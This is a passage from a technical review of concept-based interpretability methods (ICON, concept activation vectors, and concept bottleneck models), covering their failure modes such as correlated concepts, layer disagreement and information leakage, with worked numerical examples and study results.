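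Researchers trained a skin-cancer classifier after removing from its training data all 795 images that showed a microscope lens. They then pasted lenses onto a share of the melanomas in the auditing data. As that share grew, the correlation between lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. The linear probe's score for "lens" also rose, to as much as 12% of the total importance across 18 artifacts and diagnoses. CAV scores, whether from a classifier or from a difference in means, also stayed well above zero. The likely reason is that the network encodes melanoma and lenses appear only on melanomas in the auditing data, so a probe for lenses can rely on the melanoma signal instead. Moving along the resulting direction then raises the melanoma score.

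Rane and colleagues propose to score all the concepts together. Their method, ICON, asks how much of the variation in a layer each concept explains once the others have had their share. It starts from two tables with one row per image. One holds the layer's activations, H, and the other holds the labels, C, for every concept and for the outcome that the network predicts. ICON then works in two stages:

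1. It looks for a weighted sum of the activation columns, Hu, and a weighted sum of the label columns, Cv, that have the largest possible covariance. It subtracts what this pair explains and looks for another pair in the remainder, until a new pair would explain less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the tables. Statisticians call this partial least squares.
2. For each pair, it ranks the concepts by the size of their weights in v and adds them to a regression one at a time. Each concept receives credit only for the variance in Hu that the higher-ranked concepts leave unexplained.

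Suppose sex alone explains 40% of the variance in one such sum in a brain-scan network, income alone explains 10%, and the two together explain 41%. If sex has the larger weight, it is credited with 40 percentage points and income with 1. A separate probe for income would show only that income is readable. Over the whole layer, the shares of all the concepts and the outcome, plus the unexplained share, add up to 100%.

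To compare ICON with seven other methods, Rane and colleagues needed networks in which they knew each concept's true importance. They generated small images of colored shapes from a causal model with 100 concepts. Fifteen of these influenced the image. The other 85 did not, but 60 of them were correlated with one that did. The researchers measured a concept's true importance as the share of a layer's variance that comes from changing that concept in the causal model. They trained 90 networks and scored each method with an error measure that runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for complete disagreement.

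In the two layers before the output, ICON's average errors were 0.34 and 0.22, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best alternative in each layer. At the output, an ordinary regression measure did slightly better than ICON, with an error of 0.14 against 0.15. Probes and CAVs were at some disadvantage because their scores are not shares of variance, which accounts for part of their error. Comparing each method's scores only with its own avoids this problem. When the correlation between an irrelevant concept and a relevant one rose from 0 to 0.6, the linear probe's score for the irrelevant concept grew 8- to 12-fold, while ICON's grew by at most 20%.

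In the skin-cancer test, ICON attributed less than 1% of the clean network's output to the lens in the last two layers, whatever the correlation. It also detected the shortcut in networks that had learned it. Rane and colleagues trained nine more networks on images with lenses on 10% to 90% of the melanomas, and the lens's share of the output rose from about 0 in the clean network to 43% in the network trained with lenses on 90% of them.

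The researchers assumed that the lens's true importance in the clean network was zero because the network had never seen one in training. That rules out a learned shortcut, but a dark ring around a mole could still change the network's output, which limits what the experiment proves. Comparing the network's predictions on images with and without the lens would show whether it does.

Observed data alone can't determine how to divide the variance that two correlated variables share, so ICON assigns it to the one with the larger weight. This convention suppresses false alarms, but it could also hide a real shortcut by attributing its effect to the diagnosis. Rane and colleagues tested for false alarms at correlations up to 0.94, but they tested detection of the lens shortcut on data where its correlation with melanoma was only 0.30.

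They used brain-scan studies to check ICON against evidence from outside the method. One network distinguished frequent binge drinkers from people who said they never binge with 60% accuracy. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to sex, while the probe also gave weight to body mass index, past addiction and binge drinking itself. When the researchers trained the network on data in which sex no longer predicted binge drinking, accuracy fell to 53.3%. Guessing would give 50%, so removing the correlation eliminated about two thirds of the network's advantage over guessing, which supports ICON's attribution.

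Another network estimated people's ages from brain scans, with an average error of 2.89 years. ICON attributed about 77% of the variance in its output to age and less than 1% to the next few concepts together, leaving about 22% unexplained. The probe ranked employment status first after age, then sex. Retired people tend to be older, so a probe can read retirement from a network that estimates age. The researchers took the top five concepts from each method, eight in all, and tested whether the network's output was related to each one after accounting for age and the other seven. Only the three concepts that ICON had ranked highest after age showed a clear relationship. All three effects were small. The largest was for the date of the scan, to which ICON attributed only 0.4% of the variance.

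ICON is still linear and depends on the list of concepts the analyst supplies. If the bird classifier uses habitat and nobody has labeled it, ICON can still attribute habitat's influence to wing color. The unexplained share gives some warning of a missing concept, but it also includes any concept that the network encodes nonlinearly. That share was about 80% or more in every hidden layer of the skin-cancer networks, so a large value may be too common to be a useful warning. Rane and colleagues recommend following up ICON's results with targeted tests, as they did with the scans.

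### What the negative examples contribute

The difference in means depends equally on both sets of photographs. Shifting the average of the random set has the same effect on the vector as shifting the average of the concept set by the same amount in the opposite direction. But analysts choose the concept photographs carefully and take the random ones from whatever is available.

Suppose striped photographs have an average activation of (2, 1), one random set averages (1, 2), and another averages (1, −1). Subtracting each random average from the striped average gives the directions (1, −1) and (1, 2). If a class's output increases with the second number and doesn't depend on the first, its TCAV score is 0 with the first random set and 1 with the second, even though the striped photographs are the same.

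Schnoor and colleagues present this dependence as a security weakness. They choose a sign for each of three image classes and search for a CAV that pushes each class's sensitivities toward that sign. In their example, the distributions of sensitivities shift, and so do the TCAV scores. They manipulate activations directly and report no success rates, so it is unclear how easily someone could get the same result by choosing real photographs. Rane and colleagues cite work closer to a practical attack, in which Brown and Kvinge (2023) altered the importance scores by making small changes to the input images.

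A poor choice of negative images can make CAVs less accurate even without an attacker. Nicolson and colleagues trained a melanoma classifier and fitted CAVs for 12 signs that dermatologists look for, such as irregular streaks. With random skin images as negatives, the CAV classifiers were only 50% to 65% accurate. Using images that experts had marked as lacking the feature raised accuracy to between 60% and 75%.

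With the better classifiers, however, the CAV for regular blood-vessel structures was more similar to the CAV for irregular structures than to any other. Both had the same negatives, images with no such structures, so both vectors probably pointed partly toward "visible vessels of some kind". If the regular examples averaged (2, 1), the irregular ones (2, −1) and the negatives (0, 0), the two CAVs would have a cosine similarity of 0.6, although the groups differ only in the sign of the second number. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of CAVs could support a meaningful TCAV score for these signs, even though the scores had looked sensible, with irregular features counting toward malignancy in most layers.

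### Correlations the network learned itself

Concepts can also become entangled because they occurred together in the network's own training data. Nicolson and colleagues studied this with generated pictures of colored, textured shapes. In one version of the training data, color and shape were independent. In another, triangles could have any color, but every red shape was a triangle. They trained a network on each version and computed TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles".

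In the network trained on the altered data, "red" scored high alongside "striped" and "triangle". Yet the network recognized all 2,374 test images of striped triangles, so it evidently did not need red to identify them. The score was high because the CAV for red pointed partly toward triangles. CAVs for different colors also had negative similarities to each other, so the direction for "red" partly meant "not blue" and "not green".

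Rane and colleagues describe a similar result by Erogullari and colleagues for photographs of celebrities. Beards and neckties appeared almost only on men, and the CAVs for the two concepts pointed in nearly the same direction. Steering an image generator toward neckties also added facial hair, such as moustaches.

Nicolson and colleagues suggest computing the similarities between the CAVs of related concepts before interpreting any of their scores. High similarity is a useful warning, but it can't show which concept the network uses. In a third version of their data, red and triangular always occurred together, and the CAVs for the two concepts were nearly as similar to each other as CAVs fitted separately for the same concept. Finding out what the network had learned would then require a picture of a red square or a blue triangle.

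### Different layers, different answers

A CAV is specific to one layer, and the same concept can have opposite scores in neighboring layers. In the networks trained on shapes, the CAV classifiers for shapes were more than 93% accurate in every layer, yet "cross" counted in favor of the class "solid red squares" in one layer and against it in the next. In a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs, "striped" counted in favor of tigers and leopards in one late layer but showed no effect in earlier layers.

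Nicolson and colleagues summarize such disagreements with a score that is 1 when all layers agree on the sign of an effect and 0 when they split evenly. The average was 0.84 for the shape data and 0.87 for ordinary photographs, so agreement was common. But 23% of the scores for the shape data and 14% of those for the photographs were 0.5 or lower, which means that at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest.

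They also proved that exact agreement is practically impossible in a normal network. A step in one layer has the same effect as a fixed step in a later layer, for every input, only if the computation between the layers is linear, apart from a component that repeats with exactly that step. Neural networks usually aren't like this. For example, many layers replace negative numbers with zero, so adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the output by 1, but adding 1 to an activation of −3 leaves the output at zero.

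Some disagreement may reflect real differences between layers, since early layers encode simpler features than late ones. Some may come from distractors, which differ from layer to layer and can reverse the sign of a sensitivity. Testing several layers, as Nicolson and colleagues recommend, shows how much a conclusion depends on the choice of layer, but not which layer is right. In the melanoma network, a visible ruler counted toward malignancy in one layer and against it in another, yet the two CAV classifiers' accuracies differed by less than one percentage point.

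### Where the concept sits in the picture

Image networks usually keep a grid of activations, one set for each region of the picture. A CAV fitted to the whole grid can give stripes on the left a different weight from stripes on the right. Nicolson and colleagues fitted CAVs to pictures with stripes on only one side, and the large weights appeared on the same side of the grid.

The paper then uses this dependence on position to test a network that had to recognize "striped triangles on the left". Stripes on the left had high TCAV scores, while the scores for stripes on the right often did not differ from those of random vectors. The dependence was informative here because the analyst had asked about position. If an analyst's striped examples happen to have their stripes on the left, the same dependence makes the score for "striped" misleading.

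In the melanoma study, the CAV for dark borders happened to have its largest weights near the top of the image. Randomly flipping the example pictures made the CAV classifier more accurate but only slightly evened out the weights. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues instead force the weights to be equal at every position. In their tests, this raised ordinary probes' accuracy on photographs with replaced backgrounds only from 55% to 57%, so position explains little of the probes' difficulty with changed backgrounds.

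### Comparing scores with measured effects

Most of these failures would be easier to spot if analysts could compare an explanation with the effect of changing the concept. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, built a dataset of restaurant reviews for this purpose. They asked people to rewrite 2,299 reviews, changing one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) and keeping everything else the same. In a simplified example, a review that praises the lobster and decor but complains about a rude waiter becomes one with terrible lobster, the same decor and the same waiter. The collection grew to 15,089 texts, each rated by five people.

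A language model that predicts star ratings can then process both versions. If f(x) is the model's output for the original and f(x′) its output for the rewritten review, the measured effect of the change is

f(x′) − f(x)

The error of an explanation method is the distance between its estimate of this effect and the measured value, averaged over many pairs. A saliency map or a TCAV score can look plausible and still have a large error.

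Abraham and colleagues compared TCAV with five other methods. Their baseline replaced f(x′) with the model's output on a different real review that had the same combination of aspects as the rewritten one. Most of the methods could not beat this baseline. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged TCAV, because it had to predict the effect of a complete rewrite from a derivative, and because the test used the sensitivities themselves instead of the share that were positive, as is usual. Still, measures that weighted the direction and size of an effect differently led to largely the same conclusions.

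CEBaB measures a concept's effect on the output, so it can test whether a method estimates that effect correctly, but not whether a fitted vector matches the network's internal encoding. Later tests extend the comparison to the activations. Pahde and colleagues used paired images to measure how a concept changes each layer, and Rane and colleagues used a simulation to measure how much of each layer's variance the concept accounts for. Both tests depend on artificial images or inserted artifacts, because it is much harder to change one concept in a real photograph or brain scan without changing anything else.

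## Concept bottleneck models and how extra information gets through

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has concepts built in from the start, whereas an analyst who fits a concept activation vector searches a trained network for a concept that may not be there. The CBM's designers choose the concepts before training, assign each one a unit (a single number in one layer), and train the network to predict the concepts first and then the final label from those predictions alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) showed in *Concept Bottleneck Models* how to convert an ordinary network into a CBM by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a penalty for getting the concepts wrong.

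A radiologist who wants to know whether such a network detected a bone spur in a knee X-ray can read the value of the bone-spur unit. The network computes the final label only from the named units, but these units may also carry information other than their concepts, so the network doesn't necessarily rely on the concepts.

### Three ways to train the two halves

A CBM consists of two functions. The first, g, turns an image x into predicted concepts, ĉ = g(x). The second, f, turns those into a predicted label, ŷ = f(ĉ). Training requires images with both concept labels c and a final label y. L_C is the penalty on wrong concepts, and L_Y is the penalty on a wrong final label.

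Independent training fits the halves separately, and f learns from the true concepts:

g minimizes Σ L_C(g(x), c)

f minimizes Σ L_Y(f(c), y)

Sequential training fits g in the same way, then fits f to the concepts that g predicts:

f minimizes Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y)

Joint training fits both halves at once:

f and g minimize Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c)]

The number λ sets how heavily joint training penalizes concept errors. As λ approaches 0, the model becomes an ordinary network, and as λ grows large, joint training approaches sequential training. Joint training is the only method in which mistakes on the final label change g, the half of the model that computes the concepts.

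Koh and colleagues tried all three on two tasks. In one, the network used ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3. In the other, it used 112 attributes, such as wing color, to identify 200 bird species in the photographs that Heidemann and colleagues examined. The knee errors below are root mean square errors, a kind of average that gives large errors extra weight.

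| Model | Knee grade error | Birds misidentified | Bird attributes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% (linear probe) |

The bottleneck did not hurt performance on the knee task and lowered accuracy by a few percentage points on the bird task. Its units predicted the attributes much better than linear probes on an ordinary network did. The bottleneck also made the networks less dependent on backgrounds. When Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto one kind of background for training and swapped the backgrounds for testing, the ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds and the CBMs misidentified 48% to 50%. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so the attribute appeared against many backgrounds in training.

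### Correcting a concept by hand

If the model reports a bone spur that the radiologist recognizes as a flaw in the image, they can set that unit to "absent" and let f recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated an expert who is never wrong by replacing predicted concepts with the true ones. In the knee task, replacing two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. When they replaced all ten, the independent model did best, as expected, since its second half had learned from true concepts.

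Correcting the predicted concepts made one joint model slightly worse. Its λ was only 0.01, so training had put very little weight on predicting the concepts correctly. Koh and colleagues had proposed using concept accuracy on new images to estimate whether the predicted concepts match the true ones, and so whether corrections will work. After these tests, they concluded that concept accuracy and label accuracy together are not enough to predict how well a model responds to correction.

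Correction also helped on the birds, but the test favored it. Each label came from a single crowdworker, and workers sometimes described the same species differently, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows were labeled as having black wings, every crow received that label. A corrected attribute therefore described the species rather than the bird in the picture, so each correction gave the model information about the species it had to predict.

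People benefit less reliably than the simulation suggests. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), 705 participants classified either emails as fraudulent or legitimate, or sparrows as one of two species. On the emails, unaided participants were right 76% of the time. Those who saw only the model's label reached 81%, and those who also saw its concepts reached 83%, whether or not they could change them. The differences among the aided groups were not significant. Across both studies, people benefited from a CBM only when they found the task difficult, could easily recognize the concepts, and interacted with the model.

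Correcting only some of the concepts can also make a prediction worse. Suppose a model reports a spur on the thigh bone that isn't there and misses one on the shin bone. If the grade depends on the number of spurs, the two errors cancel, and a radiologist who fixes only the first makes the grade too low. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) find in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that partial corrections can worsen predictions on average too, and that the harm tends to be greater when the concept list omits something the label depends on.

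### A leak in a perfectly accurate unit

To say how much a unit reveals about the label, researchers use mutual information. For two quantities A and B it is

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. It measures, in bits, how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. If A and B are independent, p(a, b) equals p(a) p(b), every logarithm is 0, and so is the mutual information. If A determines the result of a fair coin toss B, it is 1 bit.

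Suppose a CBM has to predict whether a bird belongs to a migratory species, and its only unit is for dark wings. In this collection, half the birds have dark wings, half migrate, and the two are as unrelated as two coin tosses. Other features in the photographs, such as wing length, do reveal which birds migrate. After training, the unit gives these outputs:

| Dark wings | Migrates | Output of the "dark wings" unit |
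|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.95 |
| yes | no | 0.75 |
| no | yes | 0.25 |
| no | no | 0.05 |

Anyone who reads an output above 0.5 as "dark wings" will be right every time, so concept accuracy is 100%. The true concept reveals nothing about migration. Each of the four combinations has probability 1/4, which is also the product of the separate probabilities, 1/2 × 1/2:

I(c; y) = 4 × 1/4 × log₂ 1 = 0 bits

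Each of the unit's outputs also has probability 1/4, but it occurs with only one value of the label. The joint probability is therefore 1/4, while the product is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8:

I(ĉ; y) = 4 × 1/4 × log₂ 2 = 1 bit

That is all the information in a fair coin toss. If f answers "migrates" for 0.95 and 0.25 and "doesn't migrate" for the other two, it is always right.

A linear f would reach only 75% with this unit, because no single threshold separates the migrants' values of 0.95 and 0.25 from the other birds' 0.75 and 0.05. With a second unit that outputs exactly 1 for dark wings and 0 otherwise, f could subtract 0.7 times the second unit from the first, which leaves 0.25 for every migrant and 0.05 for every other bird. The 112 bird attributes include many near-duplicates, so making the second half linear doesn't guarantee that it can't use leaked information.

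*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) defines concepts-task leakage as a learned concept having more mutual information with the label than the true concept does. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) uses the same criterion, I(ĉ; y) > I(c; y). Both papers also count surplus information in one learned concept about the other concepts as leakage.

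If an expert replaces the unit's outputs with the true values, 1 and 0, migrants and non-migrants with the same wings become indistinguishable to f. Its accuracy then drops from 100% to 50%, even though every value the expert entered was correct.

Joint training can favor such a leak. A common concept penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the unit gives to the right answer. The outputs above have penalties of 0.05 or 0.29, averaging 0.17, whereas a clean unit would have none. But with a clean unit, f could only guess the label, giving a label loss of ln 2 = 0.69. The leak therefore lowers the total loss whenever λ × 0.17 is less than 0.69, or λ is below about 4. A larger λ may only make the leak harder to notice. Outputs of 0.999 and 0.99 for dark wings, and 0.01 and 0.001 for pale ones, carry the same bit with an average penalty of about 0.006. They lower the total loss for any λ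 up to about 125, provided f can still tell the outputs apart.

Parisini and colleagues found a similar pattern in trained networks. Their label was "yes" if either of two concepts was present. With λ = 1, concept accuracy was essentially the same as in a model that passed on only yes-or-no values, but the first unit's outputs also varied with the second concept and the label. With λ = 0.01, the outputs were distributed more like the label than like the concept.

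Training a unit to predict a concept therefore doesn't make the unit stand for that concept alone. In the example, dark wings are perfectly *readable* from the unit, and the prediction depends entirely on the unit. But the prediction doesn't depend on wing color, so wing color is neither *used* nor the network's *own variable*.

Parisini and colleagues give a hypothetical clinical example. A model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumor grade, which describes how aggressive the tumor looks under a microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but the model has no concept for spread. If the tumor-grade unit also came to encode clues about spread during training, a doctor who corrects the grade also erases those clues, and the recommendation changes for a reason unrelated to grade.

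### Knee models with a single concept

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested for leaks by training knee models with only one of the ten concepts in the bottleneck. They did this for each concept and compared each model with a predictor that received the concept's true value. If a unit carries only its concept, the model should do about as well as the predictor.

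| What predicts the grade | Lowest error | Highest error | Average over ten concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint model | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Sequential model | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Independent model | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| True concept | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.69 |

Every joint model with one concept predicted the grade much better than that concept's true value did, and the choice of concept hardly mattered. The best had an error of 0.44, close to the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts. Yet the true value of its concept was among the least informative, with an error of 0.80. That is hard to explain unless the unit carried information about the grade beyond its concept. The comparison covers only the final grade, however, so it doesn't show whether the units still predicted their concepts well.

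On the bird data, Margeloiu and colleagues compared which attributes mattered for each species in different models. They used R², which is 1 for a perfect linear match and 0 for none, to measure how closely each model agreed with a predictor that used the true attributes. R² was 0.47 for the sequential model and 0.24 for the joint one. The joint model's attributes therefore influenced its species predictions rather differently from the true attributes, even though the model predicted the attributes accurately.

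Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only regime that works as intended. They thought that sequential models had no incentive to learn about the label before the concept layer, and that these models' errors were similar to those of the true concept. But the sequential models did better than the true concept in nine of the ten cases, by up to 0.09, and equally well in the other.

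### Leaks without joint training

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that a unit can leak even if its training never involves the label. They used images of handwritten digits and two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", but removed all the 4s and 5s from the training and test images, so the correct answer for both concepts was always "no". They trained g on these concepts, froze it, and trained f to tell odd digits from even ones using the two outputs. Half the remaining digits were odd, so the true concepts would give 50% accuracy, but the model reached 69%.

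The extra information gets through because a classifier's output depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no". Two images can both be firmly on the "no" side and still lie at different distances from the boundary, and those distances vary with the shape of the digit. Mahinpei and colleagues compared the outputs with the first principal component, the direction along which the images vary most. The correlation was −0.72 for the "is a 4" output and −0.67 for the "is a 5" output. This component alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy.

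In a second example, each data point had two features and belonged to one of three concepts. The true concepts predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy, and g predicted the concepts with 87.0% accuracy. The chain of g and f predicted the label with 95.9% accuracy, close to the 99.3% of a network that used the features directly. If only the concepts had reached f, errors in g should have pushed the chain's accuracy below 74.5%. Squeezing the concept outputs into the range from 0 to 1 lowered the chain's accuracy to 89.5%, so it depended partly on a design choice unrelated to the concepts' meaning.

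Mahinpei and colleagues then replaced the concepts with random ones. They gave every pixel a random weight, added up each image's weighted pixel values, and labeled the concept "present" if the sum fell below a random threshold. The digits were 0, 1, 6 and 7, and the task was again to tell odd from even. "Hard" means that f received the true yes-or-no values, and "soft" means that it received the outputs of g.

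| Random concepts | Accuracy, hard | Accuracy, soft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

The gap between the columns shows the size of the leak, which grows from 3 to 14 percentage points. The hard values also do much better than chance, even though these concepts aren't meaningful. One likely reason is that all the weights were positive, so each sum roughly measures how much ink the digit contains, and a 1 contains less than a 0 or a 6. Good label accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a list of concepts suits the task, particularly if the list is long.

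### Missing concepts and spare units

Leaks help a network more when the concept list is incomplete. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data from three independent numbers and defined three concepts, each "present" if its number was positive. The label was "yes" if at least two were present. They trained a joint model with units for only the first two concepts.

They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case, with ties counting as half. One can work out the best possible AUC from the two true concepts. Among the "yes" cases, half have both concepts and half have exactly one. Among the "no" cases, half have neither and half have exactly one. Two random cases therefore tie a quarter of the time, and otherwise the "yes" case scores higher:

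AUC = 1 − 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.875

A network trained on the two true concepts scored exactly that. The CBM scored 0.999, so its two units must have supplied information about the third concept. Each unit predicted the third concept with an AUC of about 0.75, where a unit with no information about it would score 0.5.

In this experiment, a spare unit with no concept label, added to hold the missing information, did not reliably pick up the third concept. Its AUC for that concept averaged 0.4 and varied widely between runs, while the two labeled units still predicted the concept with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69. Even when all three concepts had labeled units, each unit predicted the other two concepts with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.67.

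Another remedy is to force the units to be uncorrelated. Concept whitening (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) does this while aligning chosen parts of a layer with chosen concepts. But uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. If a is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and b = a², their correlation is zero even though a determines b and their mutual information is 0.92 bits.

Mahinpei and colleagues applied concept whitening to a network that decided whether a digit from 1 to 6 was below 4. They aligned one part of the layer with "is a 1", another with "is a 2", and none with "is a 3". The layer passed the method's own purity checks, but a separate network could predict any of the three concepts from any single part of the layer with over 95% accuracy. The checks reduce each part to one number, but each part is a grid of activations covering the image, which contains far more information.

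This experiment shows what the layer contains but not what the network used, because the network's final step received only the average of each grid. That step also gave the parts for "is a 1" and "is a 2" weights of 0.874 and 0.056, although the two concepts matter equally to the task. Someone who read the weights as measures of importance would have wrongly concluded that the second concept hardly mattered.

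### Which part of the picture a unit responds to

A unit can also predict its concept from the wrong part of the image. In Margeloiu and colleagues' saliency maps for the bird attributes, the map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg color" missed the leg with all three saliency methods. This happened in independent models as well as joint ones, so joint training can't be the whole explanation. Margeloiu and colleagues were unsure how much to trust the maps and suggested that existing saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks.

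Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, covered parts of the picture instead of using saliency maps. Covering the body part that an attribute describes changed the predicted attribute by 0.113 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Covering an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. The model still predicted the tail's color when the tail was hidden, presumably from the body or head. This agrees with what Heidemann and colleagues found by editing out birds' bills, and faulty saliency tools are therefore unlikely to explain the whole problem. Raman and colleagues treat the problem as distinct from leakage, because it concerns which pixels affect the concept prediction rather than how much that prediction reveals about the label.

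The bird labels may be part of the problem, since they describe the species whether or not the tail is in the picture. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2024) tested this with pictures of three playing cards. Each concept was a particular card, and the label was the type of poker hand. When the cards appeared in many combinations, the maps usually placed 70% to 80% of the positive relevance on the right card. Both the maps and an ordinary CBM can therefore give sensible results.

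Furby and colleagues then built a version in which each type of hand always consisted of the same three cards. The two and four of hearts, for example, appeared only together. Most of the maps no longer picked out the right card. The exceptions included the four of clubs, which appeared in two different hands. Concept accuracy did not reveal the problem, because detecting either the two or the four of hearts was enough to predict both. It was 99.99%, slightly higher than in the versions with varied combinations.

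## Measuring leakage, and the dispute over removing it

Two concept bottleneck models can both have near-perfect accuracy even if only one leaks. Parisini and colleagues trained two such models on computer-generated pictures of solid shapes, and both predicted the concepts and the labels with accuracy that rounded to 100%. They then replaced every predicted concept with its true value, which should have changed almost nothing. One model still got the labels right, but the other's label accuracy fell to about 33%. The models differed only in λ, the weight on concept errors in training, which was 0.1 for the model that stayed accurate and 0.01 for the other.

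They measure this loss as the accuracy of a second half trained on the true concepts minus the model's accuracy after someone corrects every concept. This score covers the whole model, so it can't show which unit leaks. A model can also respond well to corrections and still leak. Parisini and colleagues therefore propose two scores that measure leakage directly.

### Two leakage scores

Concepts-task leakage (CTL) is the extra information that a unit carries about the label. For unit i, with learned value ĉᵢ and true concept cᵢ, it is

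CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

H(y) is the entropy of the label, which is the uncertainty about it, in bits, before anyone looks at the picture. Dividing by it keeps the score between 0 and 1. In the migration example, the "dark wings" unit carries 1 bit of information about migration, true wing color carries none, and migration has an entropy of 1 bit, so the unit's CTL is 1, the maximum.

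Interconcept leakage (ICL) is the extra information that two units carry about each other:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ) H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ) H(cⱼ)))

Suppose the bird model has a second unit that correctly indicates whether a bird has long wings, and that only the migrants, all of them, have long wings. The two true concepts are unrelated, so the second fraction is 0. The "dark wings" unit has four equally likely outputs and an entropy of 2 bits, the "long wings" unit has an entropy of 1 bit, and they share 1 bit. Their ICL is 1/√(2 × 1), or 0.71.

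Parisini and colleagues average over units or pairs of units to get scores for a whole model. They then trained many models in eight settings, including generated shapes, birds and skin lesions, and compared the scores with the accuracy lost under full correction. The correlation for CTL ranged from 0.49 on skin lesions to 0.84 on one set of shapes and was statistically significant in all eight settings. The correlation for ICL ranged from 0.41 to 0.86 and was significant in five. An older score, which uses small networks to predict one concept from another concept's unit, had a correlation of 0.44 on the birds and −0.06 on the skin lesions.

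On the birds, the correlation for CTL was 0.72, so the score accounts for about half the variation in how much accuracy the models lost. On the skin lesions, it accounts for about a quarter. The score is therefore useful for comparing versions of a model during development, but it can't replace testing the model by correcting its concepts.

### Four causes

Parisini and colleagues also used the scores to identify what makes units leak. One cause is a low λ, as in the two shape models. Raising λ reduces leakage but does not eliminate it. In their experiments, values above about 10 often made training fail, and leakage sometimes rose again.

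Another cause of leakage is an output format that can hold more information than the concept needs. A yes-or-no concept needs one bit, while a probability can take many values between 0 and 1 and a logit can be any real number. The lowest leakage researchers could reach was higher with logits than with probabilities.

Missing concepts are a third cause. When the researchers removed some of the concepts from each dataset, leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons.

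The last cause is a second half that is too simple for the task. Suppose the label is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. No linear function of the two true concepts can compute this label, but the first half of the model can compute it from the picture and store it in the units. Leakage rose in 7 of 9 comparisons when a linear second half had to learn a nonlinear rule. Designers often choose a linear second half because its weights are easy to interpret, but those weights mean less if the units no longer stand for their concepts.

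### Forcing the extra information out

The simplest remedy is a hard CBM, which passes only 0 or 1 to its second half. In the migration example, the unit's four outputs become two, and the information about migration disappears. A yes-or-no value could still leak information if the first half's mistakes depended on the label. Parisini and colleagues avoid this by training the second half on true concept values, so it can't learn such a pattern. Both of their scores were close to zero for these models.

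Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, try to remove the extra information from the unit itself. They point out that ordinary training only requires a unit to predict its concept, so the unit could still encode the entire picture.

Their Minimal CBM adds a penalty on I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ), the information that unit j carries about the picture beyond its concept. This is hard to compute, so they penalize the difference between two distributions instead: the unit's output given the picture, and its output given only the concept. With normal distributions of standard deviation 1, the training loss becomes

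L_Y + β Σ L_C + γ Σ ½(zⱼ − tⱼ)²

Here zⱼ is the unit's average output for a picture, and tⱼ is a target that depends only on the concept. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The weight β sets the importance of predicting the concepts, and γ sets the importance of removing everything else.

Suppose the "dark wings" unit outputs 3.4 for dark-winged migrants and 2.6 for dark-winged birds that don't migrate. Each photograph adds ½ × 0.4² = 0.08 to the penalty, and moving both outputs to 3 would remove that amount. The model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every output. Someone who saw one noisy output for a dark-winged bird could correctly guess whether it migrates only 66% of the time, so small differences no longer pass information reliably.

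To test the method, Almudévar and colleagues left some properties out of each concept list. They then measured how much the units reduced uncertainty about those properties, beyond the reduction from the true concepts alone. The table compares an ordinary CBM with a Minimal CBM that uses the strongest penalty.

| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, minimal | Label accuracy, ordinary | Label accuracy, minimal |
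|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D (generated shapes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| MPI3D (simple objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
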